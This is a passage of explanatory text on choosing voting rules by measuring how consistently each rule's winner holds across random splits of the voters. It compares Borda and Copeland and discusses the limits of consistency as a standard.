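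*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for choosing a voting rule that needs neither a correct answer nor a measure of welfare. The method splits the voters into two groups at random, applies each rule to both groups, and measures how much the two results differ. It repeats this for many splits and picks the rule with the smallest average difference. The idea comes partly from academic peer review. When a large machine-learning conference had two panels review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers, which many people took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

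Suppose 110 voters hold the four rankings in the same proportions as the eleven, and we split them at random into two groups. The groups would choose different winners in about one split in six under Borda. Under Copeland, they would do so in more than half of the splits, counting a tie as a different result, because *a* beats both *b* and *c* only narrowly. By this standard, Borda is the better rule for these votes.

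Berker and colleagues' method is itself a way of combining rules, since it can choose a different one for each profile. An early version was among four winners of a 2024 competition that scored rules partly on welfare. It achieved 99.71% of the utility of a rival designed for that exact measure, which is a good result for a general method that they had not adjusted to it.

Consistency is evidence that a decision doesn't depend on who happened to join the panel. Berker and colleagues also consider only rules that treat all voters and all alternatives alike, which excludes rules that ignore the votes. But like robustness to prediction errors, consistency doesn't show that a decision is right, because a prejudiced panel can be consistent.

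Every standard is open to a serious objection, so a designer should choose at least two before collecting any cases and report the results for each. If a combination beats its best member on both welfare and stakeholders' ratings, there is good reason to use the combination instead. If Borda + Copeland wins only when a majority of the original voters judges the disputed cases, the designer has learned nothing new, because Copeland was included to make the combination follow majorities.
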